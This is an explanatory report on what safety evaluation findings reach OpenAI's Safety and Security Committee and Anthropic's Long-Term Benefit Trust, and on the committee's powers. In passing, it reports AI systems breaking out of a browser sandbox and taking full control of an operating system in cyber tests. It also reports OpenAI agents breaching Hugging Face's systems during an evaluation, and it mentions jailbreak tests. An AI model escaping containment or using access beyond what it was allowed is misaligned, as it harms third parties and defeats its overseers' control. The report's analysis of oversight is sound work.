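# Board safety committees and trusts at OpenAI and Anthropic: what evaluation findings they receive and whether they act on them

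## What are these bodies, and what findings are they meant to receive?

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build large AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT series, and Anthropic makes Claude. Both test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and both have a body outside day-to-day management that is meant to oversee how the company handles those dangers. OpenAI has the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of its board of directors that can delay a release. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a group separate from the board whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors.

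Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). By then the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Launches bring in the money, so managers facing these commitments have strong reasons to go ahead even after a worrying test result. Anthropic used this situation as an example of the Trust's purpose when it announced the Trust in 2023, saying the trustees could ensure that the company's leaders had an incentive to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than put being first to market above everything else.

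### What a developer tests before a launch

Developers run several kinds of evaluation. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do in dangerous fields such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model cause harm or to get past its safeguards. Safeguard tests measure how well the protections hold, for example how often the model refuses a harmful request. Alignment tests examine how the model behaves when nobody is misusing it, such as whether it stays within its operator's limits. An evaluation finding is any result of this work, whether before or after a release.

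Developers compare evaluation findings with capability thresholds set in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability at which their own policy calls for stronger safeguards. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and Critical. It requires OpenAI to sufficiently minimize the associated risks before deploying a model at the High level, and to have safeguards in place during development for a model at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. Anthropic's counterpart is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Since version 3.0, of February 2026, the RSP has required a periodic Risk Report, in which Anthropic sets out the risks of its models and its reasons for proceeding.

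GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, shows how the comparison works. Two days earlier, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. A model can meet that threshold in either of two ways:

- It finds flaws that nobody has yet reported and builds working attacks on them ("zero-day exploits"), at every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems and with no human help.
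- It invents and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, when a person has given it only the general aim.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that those problems had appeared in the model's training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on the new set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unknown flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host machine, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

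The threshold doesn't specify a number. A director who saw only the 100% score would have learned little, because that benchmark uses known flaws and the threshold concerns unknown ones. The expert tests come much closer to what the threshold describes, but generalizing from a browser and an operating system to "many" critical systems is still a judgement, even if a reasonable one.

Whether the safeguards are good enough is a separate judgement, based on different findings. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set a trap modelled on an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into the company Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation. With its production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol fell for the trap in 56% of the tests, and Astra never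 did. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release.

These findings appear in two documents. An internal capability report, read by the people who decide on the launch, compares the test results with the thresholds. The developer publishes a system card with the model. For Astra, OpenAI promised the fuller safety and alignment results in the system card at launch, so outsiders could read them only after the company had made its decision. A board has to see the results earlier if they are to affect that decision. Even results delivered just before launch come late for risks that arise during research or internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of November 2026, divides the company's precautions into three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment once customers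 have the model.

### Boards, committees, trusts and staff groups

A board of directors oversees a corporation by choosing the chief executive and supervising the leadership, who hire and manage everyone else. As Anthropic explained in 2023, directors by default answer to the stockholders, who elect them, can remove them and are the only ones with the right to sue them. Outside directors usually have other jobs and depend on management for most of what they know about the company.

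A board committee is a group of directors to whom the full board delegates a defined part of its work. It has as much authority as the board gives it, and the SSC's history shows how much that can vary. When OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, its task was to make recommendations to the full board. Its members were chief executive Sam Altman, three other directors, and five of the company's technical and policy experts. OpenAI had dissolved its "Superalignment" safety team less than ten days before, and Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, expected Altman's role to draw scrutiny. A chief executive who sits on such a committee is partly reviewing his own decisions. OpenAI reconstituted the committee without Altman in September 2024.

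A trust is a legal arrangement in which trustees hold property for somebody's benefit or, less commonly, for a purpose. Anthropic's is a purpose trust whose trustees hold Class T stock, which carries the right to elect and remove certain directors but no economic rights. The trustees influence a launch through the directors they choose and do not run the company themselves.

OpenAI's internal staff group is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of employees who review test results and recommend safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the SSC "provides oversight of these decisions". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was redrafting the framework, so this wording may change. Staff reviewers know the results best, but they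 also depend most on the managers whose plans they review. Trustees and outside directors are more independent, but they see only what others show them or what they think to ask for.

### Two public benefit corporations

Both companies are Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is run for profit, but its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and a public purpose set out in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. PBC status allows directors to put safety before profit in a particular case, but it does not make them answerable to the public, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2023. Each company has also added another layer of oversight.

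A non-profit with no owners, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC. Its control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. It held only 26% of the equity when the present structure took effect in October 2025, while Microsoft held roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the Class N terms. It also requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security, instead of balancing it against stockholders' financial interests as usual. The same people fill most of the seats on both boards, as Transformer noted in *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety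 and Security Committee (SSC) and attends the PBC's board as a non-voting observer. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Trust, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC.

Anthropic has no non-profit parent. Its board has seven seats, and the Trust's single Class T share elects four of them, The Tech Portal reported. The seven co-founders hold Class F shares, which carry 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, and public investors hold Class A shares, which cannot outvote either of the other classes. Financial Express, in *Anthropic IPO*, says the Trust has five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and can only change the directors who could. The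 commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

The main dates are these:

- September 2023: Anthropic announces the Trust, which is to elect one of five directors at first and a majority within four years.
- May 2024: OpenAI's board forms the SSC, with Altman as a member.
- September 2024: OpenAI makes the SSC independent of the chief executive, and the board sets out its authority in a written consent.
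- October 2025: OpenAI completes its restructuring into the Foundation and the PBC.
- October 2026: Anthropic publishes the prospectus for its share offering, with the Trust's powers in it. Trading begins on November 19.

### Four tests and four powers

Whether a body of this kind does any overseeing comes down to four tests:

- What is it entitled to see?
- What did it in fact see?
- When did it see it?
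- Is there a documented action, meaning a decision that a reliable source attributes to the committee, the board or the Trust itself and not to management?

Policies and contracts show what findings these bodies are entitled to receive, but not what they actually receive, when they receive it, or whether they act on it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its trustees have a broad right to request information from the company. That right is most useful to trustees who already know that a particular test result exists. A committee that receives a report the evening before a launch can do little except agree.

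Documented action is the hardest of the four to establish. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that it had paused certain training for two weeks and delayed parts of the model's development and release, but it described these only as things "we" had done and mentioned neither the board nor the SSC. This is good evidence that the company acted, but it doesn't show whether the committee ordered the delay, approved it, or heard about it afterwards. Boards deliberate in private, so a body may have acted even if the public record doesn't mention it, but outsiders can't give it credit without evidence. Christiano (2026) asked for much the same standard in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, where he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

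Descriptions of oversight also tend to run together four powers that differ a good deal in practice.

| Power | What management owes the body | If the body objects | If the body stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | News of the finding or the decision, perhaps afterwards | The launch can go ahead | The launch can go ahead |
| Consulted | A request for its view before the decision | Management may overrule it | The launch can go ahead |
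| Must approve | A request for its consent | The launch cannot go ahead | The launch cannot go ahead |
| May stop | Only what its information rights provide | The body can halt the launch | The launch can go ahead |

The last column distinguishes the power to approve a launch from the power to stop one. If management needs a committee's consent, it has to bring the committee the evidence and wait. A committee that can only stop a launch has to find out about the problem in time and then decide to go against the company's plans. That is a lot to ask of part-time directors, so even a strong formal power may go unused.

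The California memorandum gives the SSC both "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions and the authority to halt a release. In the introduction to the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI describes the SSC's role as "oversight", which by itself could fit any row of the table. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, casts doubt on the approval right by writing that the committee "supposedly" holds it.

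The table does not include the Trust's main power, which is to elect directors. This power gives the trustees a say in who makes decisions, and over time that may matter more than a veto on any single model, but it works slowly. Trustees who object to a launch planned for next week could replace the directors they elected, but the new directors would still have to learn the facts, take up the question and outvote anyone who disagreed.

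## What did OpenAI's board learn about releases before it had a safety committee?

OpenAI's board had no safety committee until May 2024. The non-profit's directors supervised the company together, and their strongest power was to dismiss Sam Altman, which they did in November 2023. He was back within days. Much of what outsiders know about the information those directors received comes from people who voted to dismiss him, so it needs checking against other evidence.

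A better check became available in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland. Musk, who co-founded the company, accused Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying its non-profit mission. Several former directors and executives testified under oath, but Musk's lawyers used the testimony to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). After three weeks, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The verdict doesn't settle what Altman told his directors about particular launches, because Musk's claims were about the company's mission.

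### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had joined the board the year before, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the directors learned of the release only afterwards, on Twitter (Bloomberg, *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter*, 2024). She repeated this under oath at the trial. She said she had seen screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, The Verge, 2026). She took it as a sign that Altman had no interest in helping the board do its job.

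Two other former directors gave similar evidence. Tasha McCauley said Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Shivon Zilis testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about a launch on that scale without any communication to directors, and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised inside the company. Zilis is hardly a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives*. Robertson and colleagues noted that her answers in court often differed slightly from those in her deposition, but her account of the ChatGPT launch matches Toner's and McCauley's.

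Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, did not really contest the point when they answered Toner and McCauley in The Economist in May 2024. They rejected Toner and McCauley's general account of events at OpenAI. They wrote that the company had released ChatGPT as a research project, using GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

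This is a reasonable explanation of why managers might have thought the launch too minor for the board. It also shows the weakness of letting managers decide what was important enough to report, since they misjudged the product that made the company famous. The underlying model was not new, so there may have been few new capability results to show the directors. But a free chatbot put that model in front of a far larger public, and the directors, who received no advance notice, had no chance even to ask how the safeguards would cope.

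### What had the Deployment Safety Board approved?

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review new models before release. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, who relied on management to tell them what the DSB had decided. The DSB's closest counterpart today is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the unreleased GPT-4, according to a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the published excerpt, says that Hagey relied on insiders' accounts. *OpenAI #12*, by thezvi, takes the same facts from the excerpt and treats them as proof that Altman misled the board.

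McCauley's sworn testimony supports the main point but differs in the details. Courthouse News reported her as saying that Altman had claimed three variants of ChatGPT had gone through submission, testing and review by the DSB, when only one had done so "at the time". Hagey's version concerns approval of enhancements to GPT-4 rather than review of ChatGPT variants, but the two accounts very probably describe the same episode, since both involve three items of which only one had been cleared. If the DSB had examined a feature and refused it, Altman's statement would have hidden an unfavourable finding. If it had not yet examined the feature, there was no finding to hide, and the directors wrongly believed that a check had taken place. McCauley's words fit the second possibility better, and her "at the time" leaves open that the reviews came later.

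In either case, the directors received inaccurate notice. This can do more harm than no notice, because a director who hears that the reviewers have approved everything has little reason to ask for a safety review. The error came to light because Toner found out what the DSB had actually cleared.

The directors would have learned little about the tests behind the approvals even from an accurate list of them. Toner testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Nathan Labenz, who red-teamed GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, has said that the board did not know about the model's jailbreaks and had not even tried the model. This is one outside tester's recollection, not sworn evidence, but a board would need that kind of test result to judge a launch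 for itself.

A similar dispute arose in 2023 over GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said "no", as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel. In Hagey's account, which identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, the head lawyer denied saying this.

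Here the inaccurate statement went to an executive, not the board. The directors learned of it through Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a director himself. He collected dozens of examples of alleged dishonesty, largely from screenshots that Murati supplied. thezvi, who thinks the dismissal was justified, grants that skipping the review "was not crazy" in this case and objects only to the false claim about the lawyers. Murati said her criticism of Altman was entirely about management. She wanted him back after the dismissal and testified that the board had not followed a process people could trust.

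### The test in India

Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India is the clearest case of a release before safety review. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team from 2021 to 2024, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of the model there through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had evaluated it.

Windows Central, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says that an independent director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning it. Campbell's sworn testimony supports the claim that the safety review was missing, but the account of how the board found out rests on the Journal's reporting. TechCrunch lists the episode among the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal.

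Microsoft's public statements from the time are less clear. On November 23, 2022, a user in India complained on the company's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. That statement doesn't specify which model Indian users were talking to two years later, so it is compatible with Campbell's account, but the forum complaint doesn't prove that Sydney was running on GPT-4 that November.

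People who accept the facts still disagree about how serious they were. Campbell said the model posed no great risk, and that she wanted to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. thezvi considers the harm potentially permanent, because text from the experiment entered the training data of later models. He also writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run the test, which goes further than Campbell's testimony that Microsoft deployed the model. The criticism of Altman is stronger on his responsibility for telling the directors than on his responsibility for the launch.

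By the time a director heard about the test, people were already using the model. The directors could no longer insist on a review first and could only ask why nobody had told them.

### The dismissal and the law firm's review

When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been consistently candid with it. Toner testified that the reason was a pattern of behaviour rather than any single act. In her 2024 podcast interview, quoted at length in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she said he had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which left them with almost no way of knowing how well those processes worked. McCauley said in court that the board oversaw the business mainly through the information it received, and that the directors had little confidence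 that they could base decisions on it.

OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal and published a summary of the firm's conclusions in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. By then Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had left the board. Altman now rejoined it, and Fortune (2024) reported that three new directors had been appointed, including Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation.

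The conclusion about product safety is compatible with most of what the former directors say. Their complaint was that they could not rely on Altman's word, though some of their examples involved safety reviews. The published summary does not address how many GPT-4 features the DSB had approved, or when the board heard about India. Zilis testified that she was most troubled that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Without the underlying evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the lawyers found an innocent explanation for these episodes or thought Altman should stay despite them.

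Altman's reported answers at the trial were general. When Musk's lawyer told him that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI's broader defence was that Musk was trying to damage a competitor of his AI company, xAI. That is a good reason to be careful with testimony that Musk's side selected, but it doesn't explain the discrepancy over the DSB's approvals.

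At least some important technical work reached the old board before it became public. After the dismissal, a news report claimed that researchers had sent the directors a letter about a breakthrough known as Q*. Toner later called this "totally false" in the Cognitive Revolution interview *Helen Toner*. She added that the directors did know the research was under way, and that it led to the reasoning models o1 and o3. Toner also said she was withholding some details because she still had a duty of confidentiality as a former director and was wary of legal proceedings, but she did not think those details would change the overall picture.

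### GPT-4o and the shortened tests

In December 2023, a month after the dismissal, OpenAI gave the board a formal role in release decisions. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) reported that the new Safety Advisory Group would send safety reports to both executives and the board. Aleksander Madry, who led the company's testing for severe risks, said his team would report to the group every month. The Edge Singapore explained that Altman and his leadership team would still decide on releases, but the board could reverse their decisions. On paper, this meant the board would no longer have to learn about launches from Twitter or a passing employee.

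OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressed to rush the new tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. They also said that employees were invited to a launch party before the testing had begun. The Sun Journal carried their account that summer, and they remained anonymous for fear of retaliation. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said that the work had taken one week, which was squeezed but sufficient.

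Both sides therefore agree that time was short, but not on whether it was enough. GPT-4 had six months of testing, according to a Financial Times report cited in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. GPT-4o may have needed less, since it followed a model that OpenAI already knew well. A week can be long enough to run prepared tests, but it leaves little time to investigate a surprising result or repeat a test that went wrong.

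The public accounts concern pressure on staff and do not establish what the directors received before the launch, or when. A one-week test leaves a board little time to act. A monthly report can easily miss it, and directors who wanted to reverse the decision to launch would have had to read the results, understand them and meet in the days that remained. With the date fixed and the party already announced, even complete and honest findings could have arrived too late to matter. OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee on May 28, fifteen days after the launch.

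## What can OpenAI's committee see, and what can it stop?

OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, with Altman as a member, and gave it 90 days to evaluate the company's existing safety processes and send recommendations to the full board, which would decide what to adopt. At first, the committee had no power over any launch, and OpenAI did not promise its members any test results.

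The committee gained more power after the 90-day review. OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on September 16, that its leadership would brief the SSC on safety evaluations for major model releases. The committee would also get regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, reports on monitoring after release, and regular contact with the safety and security teams.

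The new committee had four members, all directors. Zico Kolter, who became chair, had joined it earlier that year, while Altman was still a member. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Altman, the board's chair Bret Taylor and the five staff experts were no longer listed as members.

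OpenAI described the new power over launches in one sentence, saying that the SSC would, "along with the full board, exercise oversight over model launches", including the authority to delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. OpenAI didn't say how long before a launch the briefing would happen or what counts as a major release. That leaves managers to decide which releases are major, and in 2022 they may well have thought ChatGPT too minor to mention to the board.

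### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI could not easily restructure in 2025 against the wishes of two state attorneys general. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's supervises charities that hold assets there. Both agreed not to object, and in return OpenAI accepted written terms on the SSC. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced hers in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General contains the other set. The main terms are these:

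- The SSC remains a committee of the non-profit's board and does not move to the for-profit company, the PBC.
- It can require safety measures, up to and including a halt to the release of a model, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".
- Its chair is a director of the non-profit but not of the PBC. The chair may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and receives everything that the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus any further information they get on safety and security.
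- The PBC and the non-profit must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.
- OpenAI must notify the California Attorney General before it makes any material change to the SSC's authority.

The contract and the duty to give notice about the SSC's authority come from the California memorandum. The other terms appear in both states' texts.

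The SSC can halt a release even when the Preparedness Framework's thresholds would allow it. This power matters because the framework requires no special safeguards for a model below the High level, so a committee that could only enforce the framework would have to let such a model through. The SSC might stop one because it distrusts the tests or worries about a danger the framework doesn't track, such as political persuasion, which OpenAI moved out of the framework in April 2025.

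Kolter, the committee's chair, has broad access to the PBC's board, but this term doesn't entitle him to hear about a worrying test if managers haven't told the PBC's directors about it. The other three members named in 2024 sit on the PBC's board, so they receive its information directly.

California secured another route to information. The PBC must give the non-profit the staff, research and models it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge, and the non-profit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The SSC could presumably use this provision to borrow engineers and run its own tests. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence as of September 2026 that the non-profit had any dedicated staff for overseeing the PBC.

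The approval right would be the committee's strongest power if it covered individual launches, because managers would then need the committee's approval for each one. The memorandum doesn't make clear whether it does. It describes the SSC's role as overseeing safety and security "processes and practices" in developing and deploying models, which could mean the rules for testing rather than each release. OpenAI has not published the contract, which presumably has the details. Not For Private Gain said the company had revealed nothing about this right, including whether it was still in place.

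Some evidence supports the broader reading. The memorandum describes the approval right as consistent with practice before the restructuring. Kolter, testifying in the Musk trial in May 2026, spoke of the committee asking for more data before its "final review" of a model. The SSC seems to review at least some models individually before release, whether or not the contract requires it.

### Can the committee act without the full board?

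OpenAI's September 2024 announcement said the committee would exercise oversight "along with the full board", which could mean that the committee needs the board's agreement to delay a release, or that either body can delay one alone. The answer is probably in a written consent that all the directors signed on September 15, 2024, the day before the announcement. OpenAI hasn't published this document either, and the California memorandum quotes only the phrase about processes and practices.

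The 2025 terms suggest that the committee can act alone. Both attorneys general give the power to halt a release to the SSC by name, and neither mentions a vote of the full board. In the memorandum, OpenAI told California that the SSC "has and will continue to have" this authority. Kolter's testimony is consistent with that, since he said the committee had twice formally requested a delay and met no pushback. But "requested" is weaker than "require," the word used in the agreements, and it leaves open what would have happened if management had refused.

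The question matters because the two boards overlap heavily. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted nine of the non-profit's ten directors, all except Kolter, on the PBC's board as well. If the committee needed the full board's consent, the decision would lie almost entirely with people who also direct the business. The committee has the same problem to a lesser degree, because its members D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman serve on both boards.

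The agreements deal with this conflict mainly by requiring the PBC's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security matters. California extended that rule to decisions SSC members make on the committee. Directors who serve on both boards must also attend annual training on their separate duties, given by the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked for details of further safeguards for the non-profit's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

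Even if the committee can act alone, the non-profit's board granted its powers and could presumably narrow them. California would get advance notice of a material change, but the memorandum doesn't let the attorney general veto it. The public documents also don't show how many members must agree before the committee can halt a release.

### Who would enforce a halt?

If the committee ordered a halt and the PBC's managers launched the model anyway, the non-profit could rely on its contract with the PBC, or its full board could remove the PBC's directors. Beyond that, enforcement would fall to the attorneys general. Disputes under the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", and California's Rob Bonta promised to keep "a close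 eye" on OpenAI, as Not For Private Gain reported in November 2025.

They would first have to find out. Under the memorandum, members of the non-profit's Mission & Strategy Committee are available to meet California's lawyers twice a year, and senior members of the PBC are available every quarter. The memorandum provides for no meetings with the SSC. California can hire experts at OpenAI's expense, but only to review major corporate changes such as a change of control. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations in general, but no clause specifically requires it to pass on evaluation findings or to report that the SSC has halted a model. The public has no role in enforcing the memorandum, which applies only to the two parties.

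Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony seven months later is some evidence to the contrary, but he described requests that nobody resisted. Nobody outside the company knows whether the arrangement would hold in a serious dispute over a valuable product.

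### How a test result travels through the company

The attorneys general settled what the SSC may do. The main document on how a finding might reach it is the second version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published on April 15, 2025. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards addresses the risk. That includes every frontier model the company plans to release, powerful agents that only OpenAI's staff will use, and large changes to an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides whether the framework applies in unclear cases.

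Staff begin with automated tests called "scalable evaluations". Each has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model, staff test a version that hardly ever refuses and give it the best supporting tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since somebody may later find a better way to draw out the model's abilities.

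Staff then put the results in a Capabilities Report for the SAG, along with anything that affects how far to trust the tests. The SAG considers all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a high score doesn't automatically mean that the model has crossed a threshold. The SAG can either decide whether the model has crossed it or ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by human experts or a study by an outside laboratory.

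A model that has crossed a threshold needs a second document, the Safeguards Report, which sets out how severe harm could occur, which safeguard addresses each possibility, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk remains. The SAG can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose something better. OpenAI wants the SAG's proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. The company's leadership makes the final decision on all of them.

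| Step | Who writes | Who decides | Deadline | What the SSC must receive before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | OpenAI staff, sometimes with outside experts | The SAG may order deeper tests | Before deployment, with no minimum length | No results promised at this step |
| Capabilities Report | OpenAI staff | The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold | Before deployment | No copy promised |
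| Safeguards Report | OpenAI staff | The SAG judges whether the safeguards are enough | Before deployment at High, during development at Critical | No copy promised |
| Launch decision | The SAG recommends | OpenAI's leadership | None stated | No set notice period |
| Briefing of the SSC | OpenAI's leadership | The SSC can require changes or a halt | None stated | A briefing on safety evaluations, for major releases |

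The duty to brief the committee comes from the September 2024 announcement, and the power to halt comes from the 2025 agreements. The framework's main text says only that the SSC "provides oversight" of leadership's decisions. An appendix adds that the committee has visibility into the decision-making process and can review decisions and require reports and information from leadership. The committee can therefore demand a test report, but the framework doesn't oblige managers to send one unprompted. This means the committee is most likely to hear about a finding from the executives who have decided, or are about to decide, to go ahead with the launch. Its regular contact with the safety teams could correct an overly optimistic briefing, provided that members ask and staff feel free to answer.

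The 2024 promise is also for a briefing, not the reports themselves. An oral summary could easily leave out the notes on how far to trust the tests, and a director would need those notes to question the conclusion. But the SSC can require the full reports, and Kolter testified that its requests for information had themselves delayed models. OpenAI also documents the reports that reach the SAG and the group's decision and reasoning, so the committee can ask for a written record.

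The missing deadline is a more serious weakness. The framework doesn't set a minimum interval between the reports and the launch, and OpenAI hasn't promised one between the briefing and the launch. Under these rules, OpenAI could still test a model for just a week, as it did before launching GPT-4o. The committee could halt the release until it had read everything, but part-time directors will be reluctant to order a public, last-minute delay unless they already suspect a serious problem.

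The framework's "final decision-making" by leadership is compatible with the SSC's power to halt a release if leadership has the last word within management and the SSC can overrule it from outside. Not For Private Gain criticized the framework, which predates the restructuring, for reflecting neither the division into two companies nor the 2025 terms on the SSC's power to require safety measures.

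Findings from training and internal testing may be even less likely to reach the committee. Its authority covers model development as well as deployment, but the reporting chain usually starts with a planned deployment. OpenAI can apply the framework to an unfinished model if it expects severe risk during development. In the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, staff responding to suspicious activity by OpenAI's agents linked it to a cyber evaluation on June 27, 2026, and advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Not For Private Gain. The public record doesn't show whether anyone told the committee about this or about earlier failures of the agents' sandboxes. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the breach.

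### How the framework has changed since 2023

OpenAI's first version, from December 2023, was in some ways easier for a board to supervise because the SAG was to send its reports to the board as well as to executives. OpenAI had also said that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025), which a director could check by asking for the model's rating.

The 2025 version removed the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in the work. OpenAI may now release a High model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Experts disagreed about the new version. Fortune reported that some welcomed its clearer risk categories and its attention to newer threats, such as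 models that copy themselves or evade safeguards.

The new version also specifies what the reports on capabilities and safeguards must contain, so I don't think the change is simply a loosening.

 

For a board, though, the change replaced a rating anyone could check with a judgement that takes expertise to question. OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must acknowledge the adjustment publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully. These conditions do not include the SSC's consent.

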